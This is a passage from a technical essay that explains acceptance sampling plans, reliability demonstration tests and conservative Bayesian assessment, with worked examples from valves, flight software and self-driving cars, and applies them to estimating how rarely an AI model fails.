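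According to *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024), the US Army issued inspection tables in 1942 and 1943. The Navy and a group of statisticians at Columbia University did similar work, and NIST traces the military standard of 1950, MIL-STD-105A, to these three efforts. The Department of Defense revised the standard four times and cancelled it in 1995. By then companies around the world were using it in civilian contracts. The standards derived from it include the American ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and the international ISO 2859-1, whose third edition appeared in January 2026.

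### One sampling plan in full

The items in a lot should be alike. The US regulation *7 CFR Part 43* defines a lot as units of the same size, type and style, made under essentially the same conditions.

A *single sampling plan* consists of two numbers, n and c. The inspector draws n items at random from the lot and counts the defective ones. The lot passes if there are c or fewer. Otherwise it fails, and the supplier takes it back or somebody inspects every item in it.

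Suppose a factory buys valves in lots of 2,000 and has agreed with its supplier on an *acceptance quality limit* (AQL) of 1%. The AQL is the worst process average that the two sides treat as satisfactory. For lots of this size, the standard tables give n = 125 and c = 3. If the supplier's process turns out defective valves independently at a rate p, the chance that a lot passes is

P(accept) = Σ C(125, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

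where C(125, k) is the number of ways to choose k valves out of 125. At p = 1%, the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and 3 defective valves are about 28.5%, 35.9%, 22.5% and 9.3%, so about 96% of lots pass. The same sum for other values of p gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*:

| Defect rate (p) | Chance that a lot passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96.3% |
| 2% | 75.9% |
| 3% | 48.1% |
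| 4% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 12.4% |
| 8% | 0.8% |

Inspectors usually describe the curve by two of its points. The *producer's risk* is the chance that a lot fails when the process is exactly at the AQL. For this plan, that risk is 3.7%. The *consumer's risk* is the chance that a lot passes when its defect rate is at the *limiting quality*, a level the buyer wants to accept only rarely. Under this plan, the chance of passing falls to 10% at a defect rate of about 5.3%.

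By convention, the producer's risk is about 5% and the consumer's risk 10%. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* attributes these values to experience with sampling plans, and suggests a lower consumer's risk where defective items are costly. Both sides of a contract can accept these values, but nobody derived them from the harm a defective item does.

In the terms used for AI policies, a passing lot supports a tolerance of 5.3% at 90% confidence. A PAC guarantee limits the chance of accepting a bad policy but not the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a good one. The dose assistant with a true failure probability of 0.1% had a 26% chance of failing the 299-question test. A valve supplier would refuse a contract with that high a risk of having a good lot rejected.

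Once the two sides have chosen both points, they can calculate n and c. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a buyer of lots of 500 sets the AQL at 5% and the limiting quality at 15%, with a consumer's risk of 20%. The buyer can then sample 51 items and accept the lot if they contain no more than 5 defects. If the buyer lowers the limiting quality to 8%, the sample grows to 226, almost half the lot, because it takes many more items to tell 8% from 5% than to tell 15% from 5%.

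Inspectors can save some of this work by sampling in stages. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a plan with n = 134 and c = 3, which is close to the one for the valves, to a *double* plan for the same lots. In the double plan, the inspector first examines 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector examines another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is four or fewer. The consumer's risk is almost the same, but at a defect rate of 1% the inspector examines about 106 items on average instead of 134.

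### What an AQL promises

An AQL of 1% mainly protects the producer, since a process with at most 1% defective valves will rarely have a lot rejected. It does not cap the share of defective valves in a box at 1%. A lot with 3% defective valves passes about half the time, and a lot with 5% passes one time in eight. For a single lot, the buyer can rely on the limiting quality, which in this case is more than five times the AQL.

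The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was buying parts for nuclear reactors, thought this order was backwards. Its *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) kept the military tables but changed the procedure for choosing a plan. The purchaser starts with a limiting quality and a consumer's risk, finds an operating characteristic curve that passes through that point, and only then looks at the risk to the supplier. The stated aim was to assure the quality of each lot, whereas the military procedure emphasised a satisfactory long-term average. Two buyers can therefore use identical tables and get very different guarantees, depending on which end of the curve they specify.

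Dodge and Romig also offered a guarantee about averages that does protect the buyer. Inspectors examine every item in each rejected lot and replace the defective ones, as well as any they found in the samples. The average defect rate after inspection is then

P(accept) · p · (N − n) / N,

where N is the size of the lot. When p is low, few defects come in. When p is high, most lots fail and inspectors clean them up. The worst case lies in between, and is called the *average outgoing quality limit*. For the valves it is about 1.5%, which occurs when the supplier's process runs at about 2.4%. This holds however bad the supplier is, as long as inspectors catch every defect and the test doesn't destroy the item. It is still an average, and any one lot can be much worse.

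### Why the size of the lot hardly matters

A larger lot does not need a proportionally larger sample, because the strictness of a sampling plan depends mainly on the number of items inspected. Inspecting a fixed percentage of every lot therefore gives little protection on small lots and is extremely strict on large ones. Suppose a buyer inspects 5% of every lot and accepts the lot if the sample has no defects. From a lot of 100, the buyer inspects 5 items, and a lot with 5% defective passes 77% of the time. From a lot of 10,000, the buyer inspects 500 items, and a lot with the same defect rate has almost no chance of passing.

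What matters is the number of items in the sample. The binomial formula for the valves contains n, c and p but not N. Strictly, it describes lots from a continuing process. For an isolated lot, statisticians use the hypergeometric distribution, which allows for the fact that each item drawn leaves fewer behind. The difference is small unless the sample is a large part of the lot:

| Lot size | Chance that a lot with 5% defective passes (n = 125, c = 3) |
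|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 11.6% |
| 20,000 | 12.3% |
| Endless process | 12.4% |

For the same reason, the dose assistant needs 299 clean answers whether it will go on to answer a million questions or a billion.

The standard tables prescribe larger samples for larger lots, but the samples grow much more slowly than the lots. At an AQL of 1%, a lot of 151 to 280 items calls for a sample of 50 with at most one defect, while a lot ten times that size calls for 125. The larger sample makes the decision more reliable. If the process runs at 5% defective, about 28% of lots pass the smaller plan and 12% pass the larger one. A wrong decision about a large lot costs more, so it makes sense to spend more on avoiding it.

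### Zero-acceptance plans

Some buyers reject any lot in which the inspector finds even one defect. They set c to zero, so the chance of passing is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the zero-failure test.

A zero-acceptance plan needs fewer items for the same limiting quality. The factory could hold the consumer's risk to 10% at a defect rate of 5.3% by examining 43 valves and allowing no defects, where the earlier plan required 125. However, more of the supplier's lots would be rejected. If 1% of the valves its process produced were defective, only 65% of lots would pass. For 95% to pass, the supplier would have to reduce the defect rate to about 0.12%.

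A plan that allows no defects can still be lax if the sample is small. If the factory examined only 20 valves and allowed no defects, a lot with 5% defective would pass 36% of the time, nearly three times as often as under the plan that allows three defects in 125. Chirico (2018), in *The Paradox of Acceptance Sampling*, criticizes the aerospace industry on this point. Its standard AS9138 adopted zero-acceptance plans in 2018, with the stated aim of shifting the focus from the producer's risk to the consumer's. Chirico replies that the old military plans, at the limiting quality they were designed for, expose the consumer to less risk than most of the new ones. The acceptance number means little without the sample size, so the buyer should ask for the plan's whole curve.

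Verifying a very low defect rate takes a very large sample, whatever the value of c. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995) studied a maker of car air-conditioning compressors that wanted no more than one defective part per million from each supplier. By the rule of three, an inspector would have to examine about three million parts and find no defects to show with 95% confidence that a supplier met that limit. The company was also moving to small, frequent deliveries, and Puntel concluded that for such deliveries, inspecting every part might be the right policy wherever inspection was necessary.

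### The scheme around the plan

A single plan does not account for the supplier's history. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the standard mentioned above as ISO 2859-1, adds rules for changing the plan as results come in. Edward Schilling, a statistician quoted by NIST, compared an individual plan to "a lone sniper" and a scheme of plans to a fusillade.

Inspection starts at the *normal* level. If two lots fail within any five in a row, the inspector switches to *tightened* inspection. For the valves, the sample stays at 125 but the inspector allows only two defects. After five lots in a row pass, the inspector returns to normal inspection.

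These rules hardly affect a good supplier, but a bad one feels them quickly. Let P be the chance that a lot passes under normal inspection. It takes 1/(1 − P) lots on average for one to fail, and the chance that at least one of the next four also fails is 1 − P⁴. The average number of lots before the switch works out as

(2 − P⁴) / ((1 − P)(1 − P⁴)).

*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives this formula along with one for the time spent on tightened inspection. Together they show what the rules add in the long run, leaving aside the other levels of inspection and the rule for stopping:

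| Supplier's defect rate | Lots that pass, normal plan alone | Lots that pass, with switching | Average number of lots before tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 96% | 215 |
| 2% | 76% | 58% | 10 |
| 3% | 48% | 27% | 4 |

The scheme therefore separates good suppliers from bad ones better than the normal plan does, without a larger sample. It does this by using the record of earlier lots as well as the current sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that users lose these benefits if they take a plan from the tables and ignore the switching rules.

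If the supplier doesn't improve, sampling inspection stops. Under the 1999 edition, it stopped once five lots had failed during one period of tightened inspection, and it could resume only after the supplier had taken action. A supplier with a defect rate of 3% would reach the stopping point after about seven lots.

A supplier with good results can qualify for lighter inspection. For the valves, the supplier's score under ISO's scheme rises by three whenever a sample has at most two defects, few enough for the lot to pass at the next stricter AQL as well. Any other result resets the score to zero. At 30 points, or ten such lots in a row, the supplier can move to *reduced* inspection if production is steady and the authority in charge agrees. The sample then drops from 125 valves to 50. A supplier with a defect rate of 0.5% has a 77% chance of ten such lots in a row, and a supplier at the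 AQL of 1% has a 25% chance.

The 2026 edition adds *skip-lot* inspection, an idea that also goes back to Dodge. A supplier with a consistently good record can have some lots accepted without inspection. Both the supplier and the product have to qualify, and both can lose that status. Inspectors choose which lots to skip at random, using a procedure set out in an annex, because a supplier who knew in advance which lots would be skipped could put the worst valves in them.

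Skipping lots saves money by relying on the supplier's process to stay the same. Suppose inspectors examine one lot in four, and a machine fault then produces a single lot with 8% defective valves. Inspectors would almost certainly catch this lot if they examined it, but there is a 75% chance they will skip it.

The switching rules make sense only if past lots are evidence about the next one, so the standard covers a continuing series of lots of discrete products from one producer using one production process. With several producers or processes, the user has to apply it to each separately. The products need not be physical, since ISO also lists records and administrative procedures among the things inspectors can sample. Anyone who wanted to apply the standard to an AI model would first have to decide which of its behaviours make up a lot.

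ISO calls a departure from a specification a *nonconformity*. Vandenbemden distinguishes this from a *defect*, which stops the product from doing its job. A valve that is slightly too long but works perfectly has a nonconformity but no defect. Users of the standard can sort nonconformities into classes by seriousness and give each class its own AQL. For example, a buyer might tolerate smudged labels on 4% of valves but slight leaks in only 0.4%.

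A sampling plan always leaves some chance that defective items get through, so it suits only defects that the buyer can tolerate at some rate. The military standard from which ISO's scheme descends allowed the buyer to demand that the supplier inspect every item for critical defects, and to reject a lot over a single critical defect. The 2026 edition keeps a special provision for critical classes. The Atomic Energy Commission said that if accepting one defective unit would have serious and unacceptable consequences, "only 100 percent (or more) inspection is appropriate".

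The standard has a *responsible authority* choose the AQLs, sort nonconformities into classes and decide whether a supplier deserves lighter inspection. This authority may be the producer's own quality department, the buyer or an independent body. The term is deliberately neutral about who holds the power, and nobody has settled that question for AI. ISO offers guidance on specifying an AQL but doesn't dictate one. Costs don't automatically determine it either. *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (1974) notes that the military plans, which dominated Western practice at the time, were not based on costs.

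### Mood's theorem and Deming's rule

Statisticians were among the strongest critics of acceptance sampling. In 1943 Alexander Mood proved that if a process is stable, the number of defects in a random sample from a lot is independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

This is because each valve in a stable process has the same probability p of being defective, regardless of the others. In a lot of 2,000 valves, the results from a sample of 125 therefore give no information about the other 1,875. If p is 2%, the inspector should expect 37.5 defective valves among those 1,875 whether the sample contained none or eight. But the plan rejects 24% of this supplier's lots, even though the uninspected valves in them are, on average, exactly as good as those in the accepted lots. The buyer has paid for inspection and returned those lots without any benefit.

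Some critics concluded that a sample contains no information about the lot. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, shows that this goes too far. The lot includes the sample, so with r defects in the sample, the expected number in the whole lot is

(N − n) · p + r.

A bad sample means a worse lot, but only by the defects the inspector has already found. In the valve example, knowing r reduces the variance of the estimate for the whole lot by a fraction n/N, or about 6%. If the inspector replaces the defective valves in the sample with tested good ones, r no longer helps predict the number of defects in the outgoing lot.

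The theorem also treats p as fixed. A buyer who doesn't know p can still learn about it from the sample, and eight defective valves out of 125 would be strong evidence against a claimed rate of 1%. Tests that bound an AI policy's unknown failure probability use a sample in the same way, so Mood's theorem is no objection to them.

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician whose lectures influenced Japanese manufacturers after the war, drew a practical conclusion. If the defect rate is stable, a buyer should inspect either everything or nothing. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the version in Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part, and k the cost of finding a replacement part. The average cost per part is

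k₁ + k · p with full inspection, and p · (k₂ + k) with none.

The difference is k₁ − p · k₂. Full inspection is cheaper if p is above k₁/k₂, and no inspection is cheaper if p is below it. Inspecting only some of the parts costs an amount between the two, so it is never the cheapest choice.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Each bad circuit that got into a set cost $30 to repair, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%, so the company was wasting almost 30 cents on each circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, a department store had an error in one transaction in 1,000. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so checking broke even at one error in 2,000 transactions, and the store should have checked every transaction.

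Deming's rule improves on the AQL by deriving an acceptable defect rate from the consequences of a defect. But it assumes that a final test catches every product with a bad part before it leaves the factory, so that k₂ is the cost of a repair. If the defect reaches a customer and injures someone, k₂ is much harder to estimate. Even for compressor parts, Puntel found that analysts could get completely different results by including slightly different costs, and that those unsure of their figures might exaggerate k₂ and end up inspecting everything. The buyer also needs an accurate and current value of p, which requires sampling. SPC for Excel therefore warns that "no inspection" still means checking often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable.

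Deming's position was less absolute than the rule suggests. According to Puntel, he was using Mood's theorem against sampling plans by 1950. But *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971), a speech he gave in New Delhi, still lists rules for accepting a succession of lots among the necessary uses of statistics. He argued that a supplier can't predict what a product will cost to make without knowing how the buyer will sample it. His deeper objection was to relying on inspection for quality. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* quotes his later view that this reliance is "hazardous and costly", although he accepted that safety might require inspecting every item.

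There are two good replies to this criticism. The first is that real processes aren't always stable, and buyers use sampling partly to find out when a process has gone wrong. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, explains that the classical plans limit risk to protect against unusually bad lots. Suppose that nine lots in ten have 0.5% defective valves, and that one in ten comes from a badly adjusted machine and has 8%. The average is 1.25%. The plan for the valves accepts nearly all the good lots and fewer than one in a hundred of the bad ones, so the average in accepted lots falls to about 0.51%. If every lot came from a stable process at 1.25%, the uninspected valves in accepted lots would still average 1.25% defective. So sampling is most useful when the buyer has reason to doubt that the next lot will be like the last.

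The other reply is that inspection changes what producers do. Dodge wrote in 1942 that the system he had helped develop was meant both to protect the consumer and to encourage producers to control their own processes, with heavier inspection when quality was poor and lighter inspection when it was good. Puntel considers this indirect effect much more important than the sorting of lots. A supplier with many rejected lots has to improve or risk losing the customer, and Mood's theorem does not apply to this effect.

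The argument is plausible, but it depends on the pressure reaching people who can respond to it. Deming's speech includes a chart of 20 workers doing the same job, whose defect rates varied around 2% by no more than chance would produce. None of them could have done better by trying harder. Only the managers, who chose the materials and machines, could lower the rate, so a rejected lot helps only if it leads them to act. The buyer also needs some power over the supplier. In the early 1980s Ford bought so many parts that it could require suppliers to prove their processes were under statistical control. *Attribute Sampling Plans* recommends sampling schemes to smaller companies that can't make such demands, because returned lots cost the supplier money. Returning lots works less well if the supplier has no serious competitor and the buyer needs the parts.

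## How rare a failure can reliability testing rule out?

Acceptance sampling needs a batch of similar items. The buyer of an air-traffic computer or a payroll system usually gets only one, so engineers run it under realistic conditions for a long time and count its failures. The plan for this *reliability demonstration test* sets a required failure rate, a test time and the number of failures allowed. As with a batch of valves, the buyer risks accepting a bad system and the supplier risks having a good one rejected.

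*Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* (Roltsch, 2025) describes how testers draw up these plans for new IT systems. The buyer names two values of the mean time between failures (MTBF), a threshold that is the least they will accept and an objective that they want. Testers calculate the consumer's risk at the threshold and the producer's risk at the objective, and often set both at about 20% to keep down the cost of testing. For a batch of valves, the conventional consumer's risk is only 10%.

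### From a failure rate to a test time

If failures occur at a constant rate, the number of failures in T hours follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of T divided by the MTBF. After a test with r failures, the tester looks for the MTBF at which r or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only δ. This gives a lower bound with confidence 1 − δ:

MTBF ≥ 2T / χ²(1 − δ; 2r + 2).

The denominator is the value that a chi-square variable with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. Statisticians use this distribution because its tail probabilities equal the sums of Poisson probabilities that the tester needs.

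With no failures, the denominator is −2 · ln(δ), so the test time is the required MTBF multiplied by ln(1/δ). That is 3.0 times the required MTBF at 95% confidence and 1.6 times at 80%. Each permitted failure makes the test longer:

| Failures permitted | Test time at 80% confidence | Test time at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 × required MTBF | 3.0 × required MTBF |
| 1 | 3.0 × | 4.7 × |
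| 2 | 4.3 × | 6.3 × |
| 3 | 5.5 × | 7.8 × |

In Roltsch's example, the threshold is 500 hours and the objective is 1,500. A test at 80% confidence that permits one failure takes 1,497 hours, and a system at the objective has a 26% chance of failing it (the producer's risk). Permitting no failures would shorten the test to 805 hours but raise the producer's risk to about 42%. With two permitted failures, the test would take about 2,140 hours and the risk would fall to 17%.

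The test also gets longer as the two values get closer together. If the buyer's objective were 1,000 hours instead of 1,500, testers would have to run the test for about 3,950 hours and allow up to five failures to keep both risks near 20%.

### The price of permitting no failures

The same problem arises when testers count demands instead of hours. The dose assistant whose failure rate was a tenth of its tolerance had about a one-in-four chance of failing the 299-question test. With a stricter tolerance of 0.1%, a policy that fails on 0.01% of demands has the same chance of failing the corresponding 2,995-demand test. To pass either test 95% of the time, a policy would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the tolerance.

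A developer can reduce this risk by running a longer test that permits some failures. If the plan permits one failure in about 4,740 demands, the confidence is still 95%, but the good policy fails the test only 8% of the time. With two permitted failures in about 6,300 demands, it fails less than 3% of the time. The longer test is often worth the money, because a developer whose good policy has failed by bad luck will be tempted to run the test again, and repeated attempts invalidate the guarantee.

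The statistician Abraham Wald found a way to avoid fixing the length of the test in advance. In his *sequential probability ratio test*, the tester compares two hypotheses after every result. Here, they are that the policy fails on 0.1% of demands and that it fails on 0.01%. After n demands with r failures, the record is about

10ʳ · e^(−0.0009n)

times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. Each failure multiplies this ratio by ten, and each success lowers it slightly. If the tester wants both risks to be about 5%, the policy passes when the ratio falls to 1/19 and fails when it reaches 19. Otherwise the test continues.

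A policy with no failures passes after about 3,270 demands, and each failure adds about 2,560 to that number. A single failure never ends the test, but a second failure within the first 1,840 demands does. About 72% of policies with a failure probability of 0.01% will pass without a failure, after roughly half as many demands as the fixed test with two permitted failures. The tester may check the results as often as they like, because Wald's limits already account for repeated checks. The test takes longest for policies whose failure probability lies between the two hypothesized values, because the evidence favors neither hypothesis for a long time.

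Roltsch also describes tests that take 40% to 60% less time than the classical one by using earlier test results as a prior. The disadvantage is that the supplier and the buyer may disagree about how much weight to give those results.

### A million years of testing

These methods work well for failures that occur every few hundred hours or every few thousand demands. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software that keeps an aircraft in the air, with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

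Extrapolating from the failures that engineers find and fix may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

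Testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

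Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed independently on one input in 100,000, both would fail on only one in 10 billion. But some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version makes a failure in the other more likely. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments showed that several versions were more reliable than one, but much less so than independence would imply. To measure how often the versions fail together, engineers would need the same impossibly long test.

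Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms. Suppose an assessor starts with no particular belief about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An assessor must therefore have already seen 10⁹ failure-free hours to give even odds of another 10⁹. An assessor who claims more than this after a short test is relying mostly on what they believed beforehand.

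In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that other writers had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. When a requirement lies beyond that limit, they wrote, one option is to set a less strict one, at least for the system's early years of use, and to treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Engineers shouldn't stretch the evidence to make the stricter requirement look satisfied.

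### Cheap copies of an AI model

Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The expected time until a test reveals a failure is

R · K · t / P,

where R is the time one test takes, K is how often the system receives an input in use, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted probability of failure during it. For a ten-hour mission, a P of 10⁻⁹ and tests that take a tenth of a second each, the time depends on K as follows:

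| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.1 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli did not think this would help much with the systems they were considering. A flight controller needs about ten inputs a second or more, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers also have to check whether each output was correct.

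AI models that answer separate questions can be tested much faster, because an operator can run thousands of identical copies at once. Suppose the dose assistant takes ten seconds to answer a question. A tolerance of one in a million requires about three million answers without a failure at 95% confidence. One copy would need almost a year to produce them, but 1,000 copies would need only about eight hours. Even for a tolerance of one in a billion, 10,000 copies could produce the required three billion answers in about 35 days.

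Checking the answers is harder to speed up. A pharmacist who spends one minute on each would need about 28 working years to check three million answers and 28,000 to check three billion. A developer could use another AI model as the checker. If that model misses one failure in five, regardless of the kind, a test that finds no failures still supports a tolerance of 1.25 in a million instead of one in a million. But if the checker makes the same mistake as the assistant, such as getting the dose of one drug wrong, it will miss every failure of that kind, however many copies are running.

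*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) therefore allows these statistics to be used only if every failure is detected. Littlewood and Strigini had observed in 2011 that cheap computing made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then mattered more.

Running copies in parallel is also a poor way to find failures that take time to develop. Roltsch describes a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. The battery's tracking error grew the longer it ran, and it had been running for over 100 hours. Running 10,000 copies for an hour each would have provided 10,000 hours of testing without revealing the fault. An AI agent that works on one task for days could fail in a similar way, for example if small mistakes in its notes build up.

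Whether an AI system comes under the exception also depends on how often people use it. Suppose a power station consults a model ten times a day, and the operator wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in ten years. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 11 million tests without a failure, which 1,000 copies of the model could complete in 30 hours at ten seconds per test. Now suppose a mass-market assistant answers 40 million health questions a day, and a regulator wants it to give no more than one dangerous answer a year on average. The developer would need about 44 billion test answers without a dangerous one, as many as the service gives in three years. Testing many copies at once can therefore support a strict limit on the failure rate per question, but much less easily a strict limit on the total number of failures in a very popular service.

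### 275 million miles

A self-driving car is harder to test this way because the test needs a real road with other people on it. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this widely cited figure in 2016. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles (Strigini 2021).

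The figure applies only if there are no fatal accidents. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also reports the RAND result for cars whose fatal accident rate is 20% below that of human drivers. Showing that such cars are safer would take about 5 billion miles of driving, with about 43 fatal accidents along the way.

When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, about 7% of the 275 million, and more than 10 billion miles in simulation. The simulated miles would be more than enough if the simulator reproduced real traffic faithfully, but that would have to be shown separately.

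A fleet can support claims about less serious crashes much sooner because they happen more often. If human drivers had a certain kind of crash once every million miles, three million miles without one would be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is no higher. However, a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove an equally low rate of deaths, since different mistakes may cause them. Zhao and colleagues also warn against judging safety by a decline in how often human drivers have to take over from the software, though they consider such trends useful for planning a test programme.

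### Assuming the worst about the prior

The figure of 275 million miles does not depend on anything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. For example, they may have verified a simple emergency system that stops the car when the main software makes a mistake. A Bayesian assessor can use this knowledge, but only by choosing a full prior distribution, and with so few failures the answer depends heavily on that choice, as it did for the contrast agent. *Conservative Bayesian inference* lets assessors use prior knowledge without assuming more than they know.

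The assessor begins with a partial belief that they can defend. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a fatality rate of at most g = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The assessor is 90% sure that the car meets this goal. The assessor also believes that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵, because there is always some chance that a tyre or an engine fails. They have no other beliefs about the rate.

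Infinitely many priors fit this description, and the next step is to find the one least favorable to the claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, with a fatality rate of at most b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose the car has driven n miles without a fatality. The 90% belief in a very safe car supports the claim least if all of it is placed at g, the highest rate it allows, because a very safe car is least likely to have a clean record at that rate. The remaining 10% counts most against the claim if it is placed just above b, where the claim is false but an unsafe car is most likely to have a clean record.

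The assessor then updates this two-point prior in the usual way. If w is the initial belief that the developers have met their goal, the confidence in the claim after n clean miles is at least

w(1 − g)ⁿ / [w(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − w)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of miles required:

| Initial belief that the car meets its goal | Miles without a fatality for 95% confidence |
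|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 90% sure can therefore accept the claim after a quarter of the classical mileage, while one who is 10% sure needs much more than the classical mileage. No amount of failure-free driving supports a claim that the rate is below g, since the assessor has no belief about how far below g the rate might be.

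The method guards against hidden optimism in the shape of the prior, but not against optimism in w itself. If w is 95%, the assessor needs no road tests at all, so the safety argument depends on how w is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on how many similar systems turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor starts with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A w of 90% therefore requires eight earlier successes. Showing that even one earlier car was 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion miles without a fatality. Verified emergency systems may justify some confidence, but 90% would be hard to justify that way.

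The method is also very sensitive to failures. After one fatality, the formula behind the table requires about 1.6 billion miles in total at w = 90%, compared with 69 million without a fatality and about 435 million under the classical approach. The worst prior now puts the 90% belief at the lowest possible rate, 10⁻¹⁵, because a fatality is least likely there, so the fatality counts heavily against that belief. The choice of lowest rate made no difference while the record was clean, but it now has a large effect on the result, so the assessor should justify it as carefully as w.

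### Letting small deployments justify larger ones

Companies and regulators seldom wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving before they allow any service. They start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls this *confidence bootstrapping* and uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out how fast a fleet can grow.

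A claim about a limited period can replace one about a long-run accident rate, for example that there is a 90% probability that the self-driving functions will cause no accident over the next year. The *confidence horizon* is how much longer the system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an accepted limit. Each stretch of safe operation extends it.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) proves a general result that can be illustrated with an example. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle's accident rate is low enough to ignore, and has no opinion about what the rate is otherwise. After 1,000 trips without an accident, the chance of another 1,000 safe trips is at least 97.4%. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, an assessor with no initial belief would put that chance at only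 50%.

The worst prior for this claim puts the doubtful 10% at an accident probability of about 0.07% per trip. A vehicle with that probability has almost an even chance of completing the first 1,000 trips without an accident, and then about an even chance of having one in the next 1,000. This is the worst case because a much worse vehicle would probably have had an accident already, and a much better one would be less likely to have one soon. The worst prior for a claim about the long-run rate is different, so an assessor who uses one in place of the other may get an overly optimistic answer.

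If the regulator accepts a 5% chance of an accident in each stage, the first 1,000 safe trips justify about 3,100 more. If those are safe too, the horizon extends to nearly 13,000. Ten vehicles making ten trips a day each would use up the 3,100 trips in a month, and 20 vehicles in about two weeks. The operator therefore has to control how quickly the fleet grows, or the fleet will reach the horizon before anyone has reviewed the evidence.

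Bootstrapping is a sensible way to manage the early years of a new system, and the same calculation could apply to an AI agent that a company first gives to a few customers. The first stage is the hardest to justify, because before any trips the chance of an accident could be as high as the assessor's 10% doubt, and a 5% limit would rule out starting. The first 1,000 trips therefore have to take place where failures do little harm, for instance with a safety driver in the car. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same from one stage to the next. If the initial belief is too optimistic, passengers and bystanders will face more risk than calculated.

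### Records that omit the kind of failure

All these calculations use a record of past operation, which may leave out details that matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. Some operators record which of these happened, while others record only that the monitor failed.

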